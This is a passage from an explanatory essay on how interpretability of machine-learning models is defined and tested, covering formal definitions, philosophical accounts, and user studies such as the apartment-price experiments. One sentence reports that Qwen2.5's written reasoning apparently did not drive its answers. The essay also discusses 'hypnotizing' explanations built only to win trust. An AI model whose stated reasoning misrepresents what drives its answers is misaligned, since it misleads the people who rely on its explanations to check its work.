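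If ages run from 18 to 80 and prior offences from 0 to 30, the software could store 3,906 combinations of age, sex and prior offences. But the list uses only three age bands (18 to 20, 21 to 22, and 23 or over), two sexes and three ranges of prior offences (none or one, two or three, and more than three). A judge who sorts defendants into these 18 groups and gives the list's answer for each group will agree with the list about every defendant.

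Barbiero and colleagues conclude that interpretability is relative to a user, so the same list may not be interpretable to a judge who has never seen it. They also conclude that it comes in degrees. For example, a judge who forgets the second rule will still agree with the list except about people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences. They add that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some sufficiently knowledgeable user would satisfy their definition.

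The definition accounts for secrecy. COMPAS may be interpretable to the equivant employees who know its formula but not to Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who could not show that a mistake had affected his score. A definition based only on the formula's length would miss this difference.

### Too many cases to check

Agreement on past cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones, so a complete check would have to cover every possible input. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion checks a second, they would take about 40 trillion years. (The paper says that this number exceeds the atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is about 10^80, which would take 266 such pixels to reach.)

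Barbiero and colleagues propose using concepts to reduce how much has to be checked. This works under two conditions. First, the concepts must contain everything in the input that matters to the prediction, so that someone who knew them would learn nothing more about the prediction from the pixels. Second, the translation must be sound, meaning that the model's word and the user's word apply to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do but "red" and "unum" (one) do not.

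Suppose ten yes-or-no findings contain everything that matters to the grade of a knee X-ray. The user then has to check at most 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Breaking the calculation into small steps reduces the work further. If the model combined the findings in nine steps, each with two yes-or-no inputs, the user would have to check only 36 combinations.

This saving applies only to the stage that turns findings into a grade. Someone still has to show that the network reports a bone spur when a radiologist would, and there are as many possible X-rays as before, so researchers can test only a sample. A bird classifier that responds to compression traces could pass such a test if all the photographs in the sample had the same traces.

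The list of concepts is also rarely complete. For example, knee X-rays contain signs of pain that radiologists' grades leave out and that nobody has yet named.

### Agreement without understanding

The main objection to the definition is that a user and a model can agree without the user understanding the model. ProtoPNet was usually slightly less accurate than the same network without prototypes, so an ornithologist who identifies every bird correctly would agree with it less often. If the degree of interpretability is the share of cases on which user and model agree, the black-box network is slightly more interpretable to her than ProtoPNet, which was designed to be interpretable.

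Under the same reading, the additive model for pneumonia would be less interpretable because a doctor who relies on her own medical knowledge would disagree with it about patients with asthma. This result is strange because doctors can find the asthma error only because they can read the model's asthma term.

These problems arise when h stands for the user's own knowledge of the subject, as in the paper's example of a person deciding whether a number is even. Defining h as the user's prediction of the model's output would resolve both examples and bring the definition close to Lipton's simulatability. It would still not rule out an unfaithful explanation such as the bank's one-line rule, which lets customers predict most decisions but misleads them about the reasons.

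Barbiero and colleagues have a stricter version that also compares the intermediate concepts. It excludes the ordinary bird network, which has no named concepts to compare. But they acknowledge that a model can satisfy even this version when its concepts have the wrong meanings. In their example, the labels for "zero" and "one" are swapped, and the model still correctly reports that a number is even. Similarly, if a knee model gave narrowing and bone spurs equal weight, swapping their labels would leave every grade unchanged. Researchers could detect the swap from X-rays that showed one finding without the other, but not if the two always occurred together.

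### The Standard Interpretable Model

An overlapping group, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, replaces the single test with three conditions. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to reason:

- The model's concepts mean what the user means by them. If a change makes an apple rounder in the user's eyes, the model's score for "round" must rise too.
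- The output depends only on those concepts. If the background of the photograph changes but no concept does, the prediction must stay the same.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow.

Each condition has a measure that equals zero when the condition holds. The measure of dependence on the concepts compares the directions in which the output changes with those in which the concepts change. Suppose a lender's score is the sum of debt and number of credit cards, on comparable scales, and the lender names debt as the only concept. The score responds equally to both inputs, so the violation is 0.5. It would be 0 if the score used only debt and 1 if it used only cards. This measure could expose a misleading explanation that a comparison of outputs would miss.

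For the condition on combining concepts, the user chooses a family of functions and a test that identifies it. The test for weighted sums is

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

If a grade rises by 0.5 for each point of bone spur score, the grade at a score of 1 is the average of the grades at 0 and 2, so the formula passes, though it would fail if it had a squared term. A weighted sum of 4,000 findings also passes, so a user who wants a short model must add a condition that the output not depend on most of the findings.

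Barbiero and colleagues applied these ideas to existing networks. They made copies of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red and tested whether three networks that handle images and text could rank the copies by redness. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when a pair of images appeared in the opposite order. One of the three was CLIP, so a concept called "red" in a model that relies on CLIP's ratings may not track redness. The researchers also tested the written reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 produced with its answers. The violation was above 0.8, which suggests that the answers depended mostly on something other than the reasoning.

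The paper also grades many well-known methods on the three conditions:

| Method | Concepts match the user's | Output depends only on concepts | User can follow the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | No | No | No |
| Decision tree | No | No | No |
| SHAP | No | No | No |
| ProtoPNet | Not by default, but fixable later | Yes | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | No |

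These grades go wrong because they rate a method without considering the data. They rank a decision tree with three questions about age and prior offences as less interpretable than ProtoPNet. Barbiero and colleagues explain that in linear models and trees, the inputs are merely assumed to mean something to the user. This complaint is fair for pixels, or for the engineered variables that doctors could not interpret in the intensive-care model, but not for a person's age. Once a user accepts the columns as concepts, the rearrest list and the credit scorecard can meet all three conditions.

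ProtoPNet satisfies the condition on outputs because its final sum depends only on its similarity scores, even though people saw little relation between those scores and the pictures.

The conditions don't exclude leakage either. The condition on concepts requires the model's score for bone spur to rise whenever the radiologist's does, but it allows the score to rise when the knee has a cyst too. The grade still depends only on the model's scores for the findings, so a model whose bone spur score carries information about cysts can meet all three conditions.

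Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their evidence comes from small language models trained on simple stories. A model that predicted the next word from 623 concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of uncertainty) of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, an unnamed part that supplies what the concepts miss, closed most of the gap.

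The accuracy therefore came from the residual, the part without named concepts. When the residual is on, the output can change even if no concept does, which violates the paper's own condition. Users can still switch it off and recover the model that training on the concepts alone would have produced. In the full model, changing a concept also affected predictions about twice as much as it did with an unrestricted residual. But the results show that a partly interpretable model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

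The Standard Interpretable Model is closer to a template for definitions than a single definition. Barbiero and colleagues compare changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry. They leave open whether their three conditions are enough. The template still improves on calling a model "useful to someone", because its designer has to specify the user, the vocabulary and the permitted calculations in a form others can measure.

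### Counting bits

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's length instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Rao counts a function as interpretable if K(f) is no more than a threshold k, which represents how much a person can take in. If k were 10, at most 2,047 functions would qualify, because there are only 2,047 possible programs of up to ten bits.

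Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's program would be shorter than the shortest program that computes the model, which is impossible.

The theorem makes precise Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. But a difference on one input may not matter. An explanation could match a credit model for everyone who will ever apply and differ only for an impossible applicant, such as one aged 400. Like Rudin's argument, the theorem doesn't apply to counterfactuals or other statements that describe only part of a model.

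Rao infers that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error, and suggests that the EU's AI Act may have contradictory requirements. But the theorem shows only that the error can't be zero. The Act also requires transparency and explanation, but not a short function that imitates the entire model.

A smooth function can be described by dividing each input's range into steps and recording one value for every combination of steps. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 values and 46 inputs need 10^46. Rao says this growth helps explain why models with many inputs are hard to explain. However, these counts are only upper limits for functions with no other known structure. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, but its 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms would need only 1,460 values at ten steps per input.

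The threshold gives sensible answers at the extremes, since the three-rule list needs a much shorter program than 500 decision trees do, but it is hard to apply more exactly. No general procedure can calculate K, so Rao estimates it from the size of a model, such as the number of rules and conditions in a list. K also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. That amount is trivial for a billion-bit program but could exceed the length of a three-rule list.

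Length also leaves out much of what people need from a readable model. Replacing "age" and "prior offences" with anonymous codes would not lengthen the rearrest list, but a judge could no longer make sense of it. A short program can find the winner of a chess endgame by trying every continuation, yet no person could work through the search. If a network with a million parameters made exactly the same predictions as the three-rule list, it would have the same K, even if nobody knew they matched. The hospital readmission model might exceed any reasonable threshold, even though a doctor can read each of its terms.

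### An explanation nobody can understand

Some philosophers think the trouble comes from confusing several ideas. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that even very complex neural networks are explainable, and that people who deny this usually mean they can't understand the explanation.

They begin with four established accounts of scientific explanation. According to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and observed facts. The other three accounts involve statistical laws, causal processes, or the parts of a mechanism and their activities. None of the four limits how complex an explanation can be. For example, a conclusion that follows from one law also follows from a hundred detailed laws that together imply that law.

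Their main example is a network that assesses breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. In a clinic, its assessments matched experts' 90% of the time. To explain one of its answers by deduction, a person could list the values of the pixels, every weight in the network and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The answer follows from this list, but nobody could keep it all in mind. Erasmus and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, and understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation.

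In their account, to interpret an explanation is to turn it into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be exact but cover fewer cases. For example, a network that outputs the absolute value of a number returns the number unchanged when it is positive. The new explanation may also be approximate, like the formulas that LIME produces.

This account helps distinguish what different methods achieve. Publishing the weights of a secret network would let outsiders explain its outputs but would do little to help them understand the network. A correct description of what a group of neurons does would explain the same mechanism at a higher level and would probably be easier to understand.

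Erasmus and colleagues' definition is less useful for choosing a model. The bank's four-term score and its 500 trees are both explainable, and both are interpretable if someone can produce an understandable explanation of them. The misleading one-line rule seems to qualify as an interpretation of the trees, because it is easier to understand and gives similar outputs. Erasmus and colleagues require a suitable relationship between the old explanation and the new one. But when they discuss approximation, they give the squared difference between outputs as an example of a measure, and that can't show whether a model uses debt or credit cards.

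Other philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, hold that an explanation must suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that this confuses being an explanation with being a good one. The distinction matters in philosophy, but it won't help someone refused credit. Under European law, a complete list of the model's weights would not be enough, even if it counted as an explanation.

### Doing without the word

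The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that a definition is worth pursuing. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the term has no precise meaning and that people want interpretable models as a means to other goals, which they can pursue directly. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her worry, the search for a definition reduces every problem with opaque models to a need for more transparency.

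Several of the cases support her. Researchers tested a pneumonia detector in Indiana and found that it worked badly at new hospitals. ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants without knowing the formula. Even Rodríguez may not have needed the formula, because the company could have corrected the mistake on his form, run the software again and told him whether his score changed.

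Krishnan's approach works less well when nobody knows what to test for. Researchers noticed the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data only when they read the additive model's curves. Krishnan could answer that finding unexpected errors is itself a goal, and that people should compare all the ways of achieving it. That seems right, but readable models would be one of those ways, so researchers would still need to specify what makes a model readable. Erasmus and colleagues similarly reply that having other solutions doesn't make defining interpretability pointless.

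### Several notions instead of one

Räz and the philosopher Claus Beisbart are less sceptical. In *Philosophy of Science at Sea* (2022), they treat interpretability as several distinct notions, each of which philosophers can try to clarify.

The best argument for this pluralism is that the same model can satisfy one notion of interpretability and fail another. The readmission model is decomposable but not simulatable, while the network with eleven parameters is probably simulatable but not decomposable. ProtoPNet's final arithmetic is easy to follow but its comparisons are not, and a single score for the whole model would hide this difference.

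A developer who claims that doctors can read each term of a model has made a claim that others can test, as Hegselmann and colleagues did by having doctors review a model term by term. Pluralism may let developers choose whichever notion their model satisfies, but they can already do that by calling a model interpretable without defining the word, which gives others no specific claim to test.

A supporter of a single definition could reply that all these notions are versions of the same square. Barbiero and colleagues argue that inference equivariance covers earlier informal definitions, such as a user's ability to predict a model's results correctly. The square can also represent decomposability, but only if someone draws a separate one for each part of the model. A square around the entire readmission model would require a doctor to predict its final output, while one around a single curve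 would require her to predict only that curve's contribution to the risk. The single definition can therefore cover both notions, but someone must first choose which part of the model the user has to understand.

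## How the standard changes with data, audience, purpose and stakes

Which part of a model a person has to understand depends on who she is and what she wants to do with it. The eight cases differ in both:

| Case and input | Main user | What people can read | What stays opaque | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest: age, sex, prior offences | Judge or defendant | The whole rule list | How far the records reflect police work | Accuracy on set-aside records |
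| Pneumonia deaths: 46 facts about each patient | Doctor | Each curve and heat map | How past treatment affected the outcomes | Accuracy on set-aside patients |
| Credit: 23 facts from credit bureaus | Lender or applicant | Tables of points | The calculation behind the "external risk estimate" | Accuracy on past applications |
| Manholes: cable records and trouble tickets | Engineer | A weighted sum, with report cards | Errors and gaps in the records | Events in the following year |
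| Birds: photographs | Birdwatcher | Matched patches and their points | Why the model treats two patches as similar | Accuracy; experiments with people online |
| Knee arthritis: X-rays | Radiologist | Ten named findings | How the network scores each finding | Accuracy; simulated corrections |
| Chest disease: X-rays | Radiologist | Regions that affected the score | How the network used those regions | Randomised networks; experiments with radiologists |
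| Language models: text | Researcher | Descriptions of single neurons | How the neurons combine | Switching neurons off or replacing their activations |

Only the chest X-ray research tested the intended users doing their own job with and without the explanation. Nobody tested the three-rule list with judges, and FICO did not ask whether the credit explanations would help applicants.

People who say that interpretability depends on context may mean that different features make different models understandable. Sparsity, for example, helps with a table of prior offences but not with pixels. They may also mean that some people need to understand a model better than others do, as a doctor does compared with a birdwatcher, who can check the model's answer by looking at the bird again. Or they may mean that some uses, such as sorting post, require no understanding at all. Someone could accept the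 first of these claims and still believe that people must fully understand every model that affects them. Rudin's remark that interpretability is specific to the domain concerns what makes a model understandable, while her argument about high-stakes decisions concerns whether people need to understand it.

### Data: who supplies the names

The columns in a table of court records have clear meanings because people chose what to record beforehand. Someone defined a prior offence, and clerks then counted them. A camera records only the light at each point, so an image model has to form meaningful features from pixels before anyone can interpret it. ProtoPNet uses patches of training photographs, the knee model uses radiologists' terms, and researchers who study neurons look for meanings after training. In all three cases, the name or picture may not match what the network responds to.

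Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, show why a short formula is not enough. They imagine a system that predicts traffic jams from street cameras, using a simple rule for one junction that more activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, a traffic engineer learns nothing from the rule. If they show the turn-off from a main road to the junction, she can see why the rule works and foresee that roadworks might make it fail. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the pixels depict but not why activity there predicts a jam at the junction.

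The rule is equally short in each case. The rule about scattered pixels lacks what Nyrup and Robinson call a semantic mapping, a link between the model and things the engineer has concepts for. The engineer does have concepts for the things in the car park rule, but lacks the domain knowledge to connect them to traffic at the junction.

Tables can have the same problems. Doctors could not interpret some of the engineered variables in the intensive-care model, although every column had a name. They could read the chest-pain curve in the pneumonia model, but they needed to know how hospitals treat chest pain to make sense of it. The difference is that someone has usually done most of the naming before a table reaches the model. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, finds a similar limit in heat maps, which can show why a network gave its answer only if the highlighted pixels look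 like something people recognise. The data therefore affect which methods make a model readable, but for tables and images alike, its parts have to mean something to the reader. (Noisy outcomes affect whether a short model can be accurate, not whether anyone can read it.)

### Audience: one score, four readers

Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a system is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Opacity therefore depends on the person, because someone else may know those elements. In a bank that uses a model of loan risk, a clerk has to know that dates of birth start with the year. The employee who decides on loans has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner has to know whether the model treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk.

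Zednik distinguishes what a system does (which output it gives for which input) from why it does it (which regularities in the world it relies on). He thinks clerks mostly need to know the "what" and applicants the "why". In his view, applicants may learn which factors counted but not how the system calculates with them, because the data belong to the applicant and the calculation belongs to the company. That is too little for someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who wanted to show that a mistake had affected his COMPAS score.

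In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) group people by their goals rather than their jobs. Engineers want to build or improve a system, so they need to know how it works internally. Users want to do something with it, so they need to know what it is for and when it works. "Affectees", the people whose lives it affects, can usually change only the inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have changed the result. They can know this without knowing how the system works, just as someone can know that a program returns x² − y² without knowing whether it subtracts one square from the other or multiplies (x − y) by (x + y).

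Nyrup and Robinson call a model explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can tell that audience what it needs to know to draw the inferences a given purpose requires. Whoever is discussing the model sets the purpose, regardless of what the audience wants. For example, a defendant may have no interest in checking his risk score, but a court can still ask whether he could.

To compare the needs of different readers, suppose a court uses this five-term score, loosely modelled on the outline of COMPAS's violence score:

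score = 10 − 0.1 × age − 0.1 × age at first arrest + past violent offences + 0.5 × missed court dates + 1 if unemployed.

A total of 8 or more means high risk. A 30-year-old man was first arrested at 20, has one past violent offence and two missed court dates, and is out of work. His score is 10 − 3 − 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. A judge, the defendant, a developer and an auditor could all do this sum, so the score is simulatable for each of them. But they want to know different things:

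- The defendant says that a clerk recorded one of the missed dates by mistake. Without it, he scores 7.5 and is no longer high risk. The formula gives him what he needs to show that the mistake matters.
- The judge can see that the score ignores the current charge and already counts unemployment, so she knows not to count unemployment twice. She also needs to know how many people with a score of 8 went on to commit a violent offence, which the formula doesn't tell her.
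- The developer wants to know whether 0.5 is the right weight for a missed date. She needs the training data and the fitting procedure.
- The auditor can see that the formula leaves out race. To find out whether unemployment stands in for race, or whether the errors fall more heavily on one group, he needs thousands of past scores and outcomes, like those ProPublica used.

Publishing the formula would therefore help the defendant a lot and the auditor much less, though both can read it equally well. Zhou and Danks do not treat auditors as a separate group. Auditors may want to know how the inputs affect the output, how the system works internally, or both.

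People in the same role also differ in which explanations suit them. A NIST review found systematic differences in whether people prefer to base decisions on detailed explanations or on less precise interpretations. In interviews described in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, doctors said they explained diagnoses with arguments, test results, images or analogies, depending on the patient and the stage of the diagnosis. A developer who gives every patient the same heat map therefore offers less variety than these doctors do.

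### Purpose: following an equation and knowing what it means

A judge can use a score without knowing why it predicts violence, but a scientist often wants a model in order to learn how something works. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed research on software that looks for short equations in data. All 16 papers they classified treated sparsity as at least part of what makes an equation interpretable, and only two also included physical meaning.

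Rowan and Doostan use a thought experiment to argue that a short equation can be uninterpretable. An engineer presses on the end of a beam with force F and measures how far it moves, u. The software finds

u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the equation u = 2F − 0.1F² predicts that the beam moves 10 units under a force of 10 but only 7.5 under a force of 15. An engineer recognises 2F as ordinary elasticity and −0.1F² as a stiffening effect, and she knows not to believe that pressing harder would bend the beam less. If F is instead the hours a student spends preparing for an exam, and u is the student's result compared with the average, the equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what −0.1F² represents or whether 15 hours of study is worse than 10.

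Rowan and Doostan also consider a long equation for the energy stored in a stretched material to be interpretable. It is full of logarithms and exponentials, so nobody could predict its behaviour at a glance, but researchers know what it represents. Rowan and Doostan would call it interpretable even if it were a large neural network. By their definition, a learned model is interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured component of a model that follows from them. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer may take thermodynamics as basic, while a statistical physicist derives it from a deeper theory.

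Rowan and Doostan say that under this definition, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were not interpretable until Newton derived them from his mechanics about 70 years later. New basic principles can't be interpretable at all, because there is nothing more basic to derive them from. Yet astronomers could follow Kepler's laws and use them to predict where a planet would be.

The distinction Gambhir and colleagues draw between interpretable and explainable models fits this case better. Kepler's laws were interpretable, because people could understand their structure, but not yet explainable, because nobody could connect them to established physics. Gambhir and colleagues describe a similar situation today, in which cosmologists use simple formulas for the density of the clumps of dark matter around galaxies. Cosmologists know how each parameter changes the density curve but can't explain why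 the curve has that shape.

Other scientific work needs less interpretability. Physicists often train a network to imitate a slow simulation to get results faster. Gambhir and colleagues say that physicists need not follow the network's calculation closely, but they must know when it matches the simulation and when it fails. If a bank trains a second model to imitate its black box so that it can explain decisions to customers, matching outputs are not enough.

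Rowan and Doostan propose their definition only for the physical sciences, and it would work badly elsewhere. A hospital that accepted any model whose output had a known meaning would have to accept a neural network that gives a probability of death, even if no doctor could find the asthma error in it. Requiring every model to follow from basic principles would force a court to reject the three-rule list, because nobody derived it from a theory of crime.

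Purposes can also differ within medicine. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. It was right for 88% of patients in a test that included a second hospital. The model is a weighted sum of nine inputs, including the patient's age and activity in named regions of the brain. Its developers called it interpretable, but Nyrup and Robinson ask what three kinds of reader could do with it:

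- A neuroscientist can easily compare its weights with earlier research, so for her the model is highly explainable.
- A doctor deciding whether to adopt it in a hospital with different patients needs to know whether the same patterns will hold there. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty all affect activity in one of the brain networks it uses. Nobody knows whether they also affect it after a brain injury.
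- A doctor treating one patient may have a blood test that contradicts the model. To weigh the two, she needs to know whether they measure the same process in the brain, and the formula can't tell her.

They conclude that the model is not fully explainable for either doctor. The doctors lack knowledge of the brain, and redesigning this nine-term sum would not provide it. One could equally say that the model is easy to read and neuroscience is incomplete. The advantage of this wording is that it makes clear the hospital should test the model on its own patients instead of asking for a simpler one.

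### Stakes: how much understanding to require

The stakes can change how well people should understand a model without changing what understanding consists of. Suppose a lender uses the same credit scorecard to refuse loans and to choose who receives an advertisement. Its table of points is equally easy to read in both uses. But a wrong refusal does more harm than an unwanted advertisement, so with loans the lender has more reason to make sure that people understand the score and can correct it.

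Higher stakes also tend to widen a model's audience. A refused applicant may appeal, and a regulator or a court may then examine the score. Each has a purpose that nobody had when the lender was choosing who should receive an advertisement. The meaning of "interpretable" seems to change with the stakes, perhaps because the audience and purpose change too.

High stakes do not always call for an explanation of each prediction. In 2018 a British House of Lords committee said that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life must be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. But Nyrup and Robinson cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where doctors wanted to know which data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused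 the sepsis, because they would treat it the same way regardless. Two specially trained nurses monitored the tool and turned its output into advice for the doctors.

Zhou and Danks argue that intelligibility matters only as far as it helps people achieve their goals, so someone who can achieve all her goals with a black box has no reason to demand an intelligible model. This fits the sepsis doctors, and also the aircraft collision system that Doshi-Velez and Kim thought needed no explanation. It also explains why a defendant needs more, since one of his goals is to challenge a wrong decision. But he may also believe that a court owes him its reasons even if knowing them would change nothing. Zhou and Danks could count receiving reasons as another of his goals, but then he would value the reasons for their own sake, which is close to the view they reject, that intelligibility has value in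 itself.

### What people did with a clear model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps its users. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices using a linear model that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and almost always the same prediction. In the first three experiments, the model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output.

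In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's output best, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

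Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than one that was otherwise identical but had a single bathroom. The experiments differed in how well people corrected such mistakes:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
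|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | People corrected the mistake less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning; no significant difference with it |

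The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, the formula no longer did harm when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which supports this explanation. In the first two experiments, people did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating ordinary prices when they saw the eight-fact formula, which displayed the most information.

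The formula helped the researchers, who could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. A formula can therefore help someone who has time to search a model for weaknesses but distract someone who is working through a list of cases. The doctors who found errors in medical curves were also inspecting a model rather than using it to treat a patient.

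The participants were laypeople using one kind of model in one domain, so judges with a rule list might do better. People who saw the model that used only two facts may also have distrusted it for leaving out facts they could see. But the experiments show that simulating a model and catching its mistakes are different abilities, and that improving one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

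Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior" rather than by what appeals to the people who build models. But their own warning message helped people correct the model's mistakes while giving them no information about how the model worked. By their definition, the message would have made the model more interpretable. User behaviour seems better treated as evidence of whether a readable model helps with a given task.

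In more recent studies, the benefit also depends on the task and the person. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, heat maps helped factory workers catch a program's mistakes but did not help radiologists do so. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a review, reports that less experienced clinicians seem to gain most from AI advice, and that the format of the output can influence how clinicians interpret it.

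Asking users for their opinion is a weaker test. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* proposes evaluating explanations partly by how they change clinicians' view of whether a system is suitable for clinical use. In the first price experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-fact black box, but they did not follow the model any more closely.

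### Can a designer call any model interpretable?

If a model can be interpretable for one purpose and not for another, its designer could choose whichever purpose suits the model. Rudin's phrase "useful to someone" leaves room for this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) gives the more worrying example of a program whose explanations are meant only to make more cancer doctors trust its diagnoses. "A hypnotizing explanation" would meet that standard.

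Nyrup and Robinson consider an even more extreme case, in which a program predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and the family asks why. If the only purpose of the answer is to help the family tell a coherent story about the illness, and the family believes in astrology, then the positions of the stars would count as a good explanation. They accept this but argue that it is not a serious problem, because in almost every real conversation about a patient, truth is also a goal, and astrology doesn't provide it. They compare "explainable" with "big", a word that people can use correctly even though what is big for an atom is small for almost anything else. Critics can also object to the purpose itself, by arguing that it is paternalistic to give a family only a coherent story.

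This reply shows that the standard isn't arbitrary once someone has chosen the audience and purpose, but a designer could still choose them after seeing which tests the model passed. In medicine, nobody can point to an accepted standard, because *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) still finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation for medical AI.

One remedy is to name the user and the task before taking any measurements. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses before each experiment. If they had wanted to promote the two-fact model and had picked a task afterwards, they could have reported only the finding that people were good at predicting its output. Gambhir and colleagues similarly say physicists should decide beforehand what they will do in response to an explanation. Otherwise, physicists may accept the explanations that match their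 expectations and find reasons to ignore the rest.

Naming a task in advance doesn't help if the task is too easy. People could predict ProtoPNet's answers without looking at the bird, and the bank's customers could predict most of its decisions from a one-line rule that might give the wrong reasons for them.

A task closer to what customers need would reveal the flaw in that rule. The bank could ask refused applicants to name a change that would get them the loan, then run the altered application through the model. An applicant with the four-term score could offer to reduce her debt below 40% of her income, and her altered application would pass. An applicant with the one-line rule might give the same answer, but if the model relies on the number of credit cards, her application would fail again. A standard that depends on the user's purpose can therefore be stricter than a general test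 of whether people can predict the output.

Separate checks on the explanation itself would also help. *Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes checking, in order, whether medical software's explanations are consistent, plausible, faithful to the model and useful. A hypnotising explanation might seem plausible, but it should fail the faithfulness check before anyone asks whether doctors find it useful.

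Someone other than the designer should probably choose the task, since the designer has a reason to choose an easy one. The EU's Court of Justice did something like this for credit assessments. Zhou and Danks's short list of needs also narrows the choice. A company could not meet those needs by showing that its engineers understand a model if refused applicants can't tell what would have changed the result.

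Such tests are expensive and rare, and each result applies only to the people and task tested. A company that has shown judges can use its risk score would need a new test before claiming that defendants can use the score to contest a decision.
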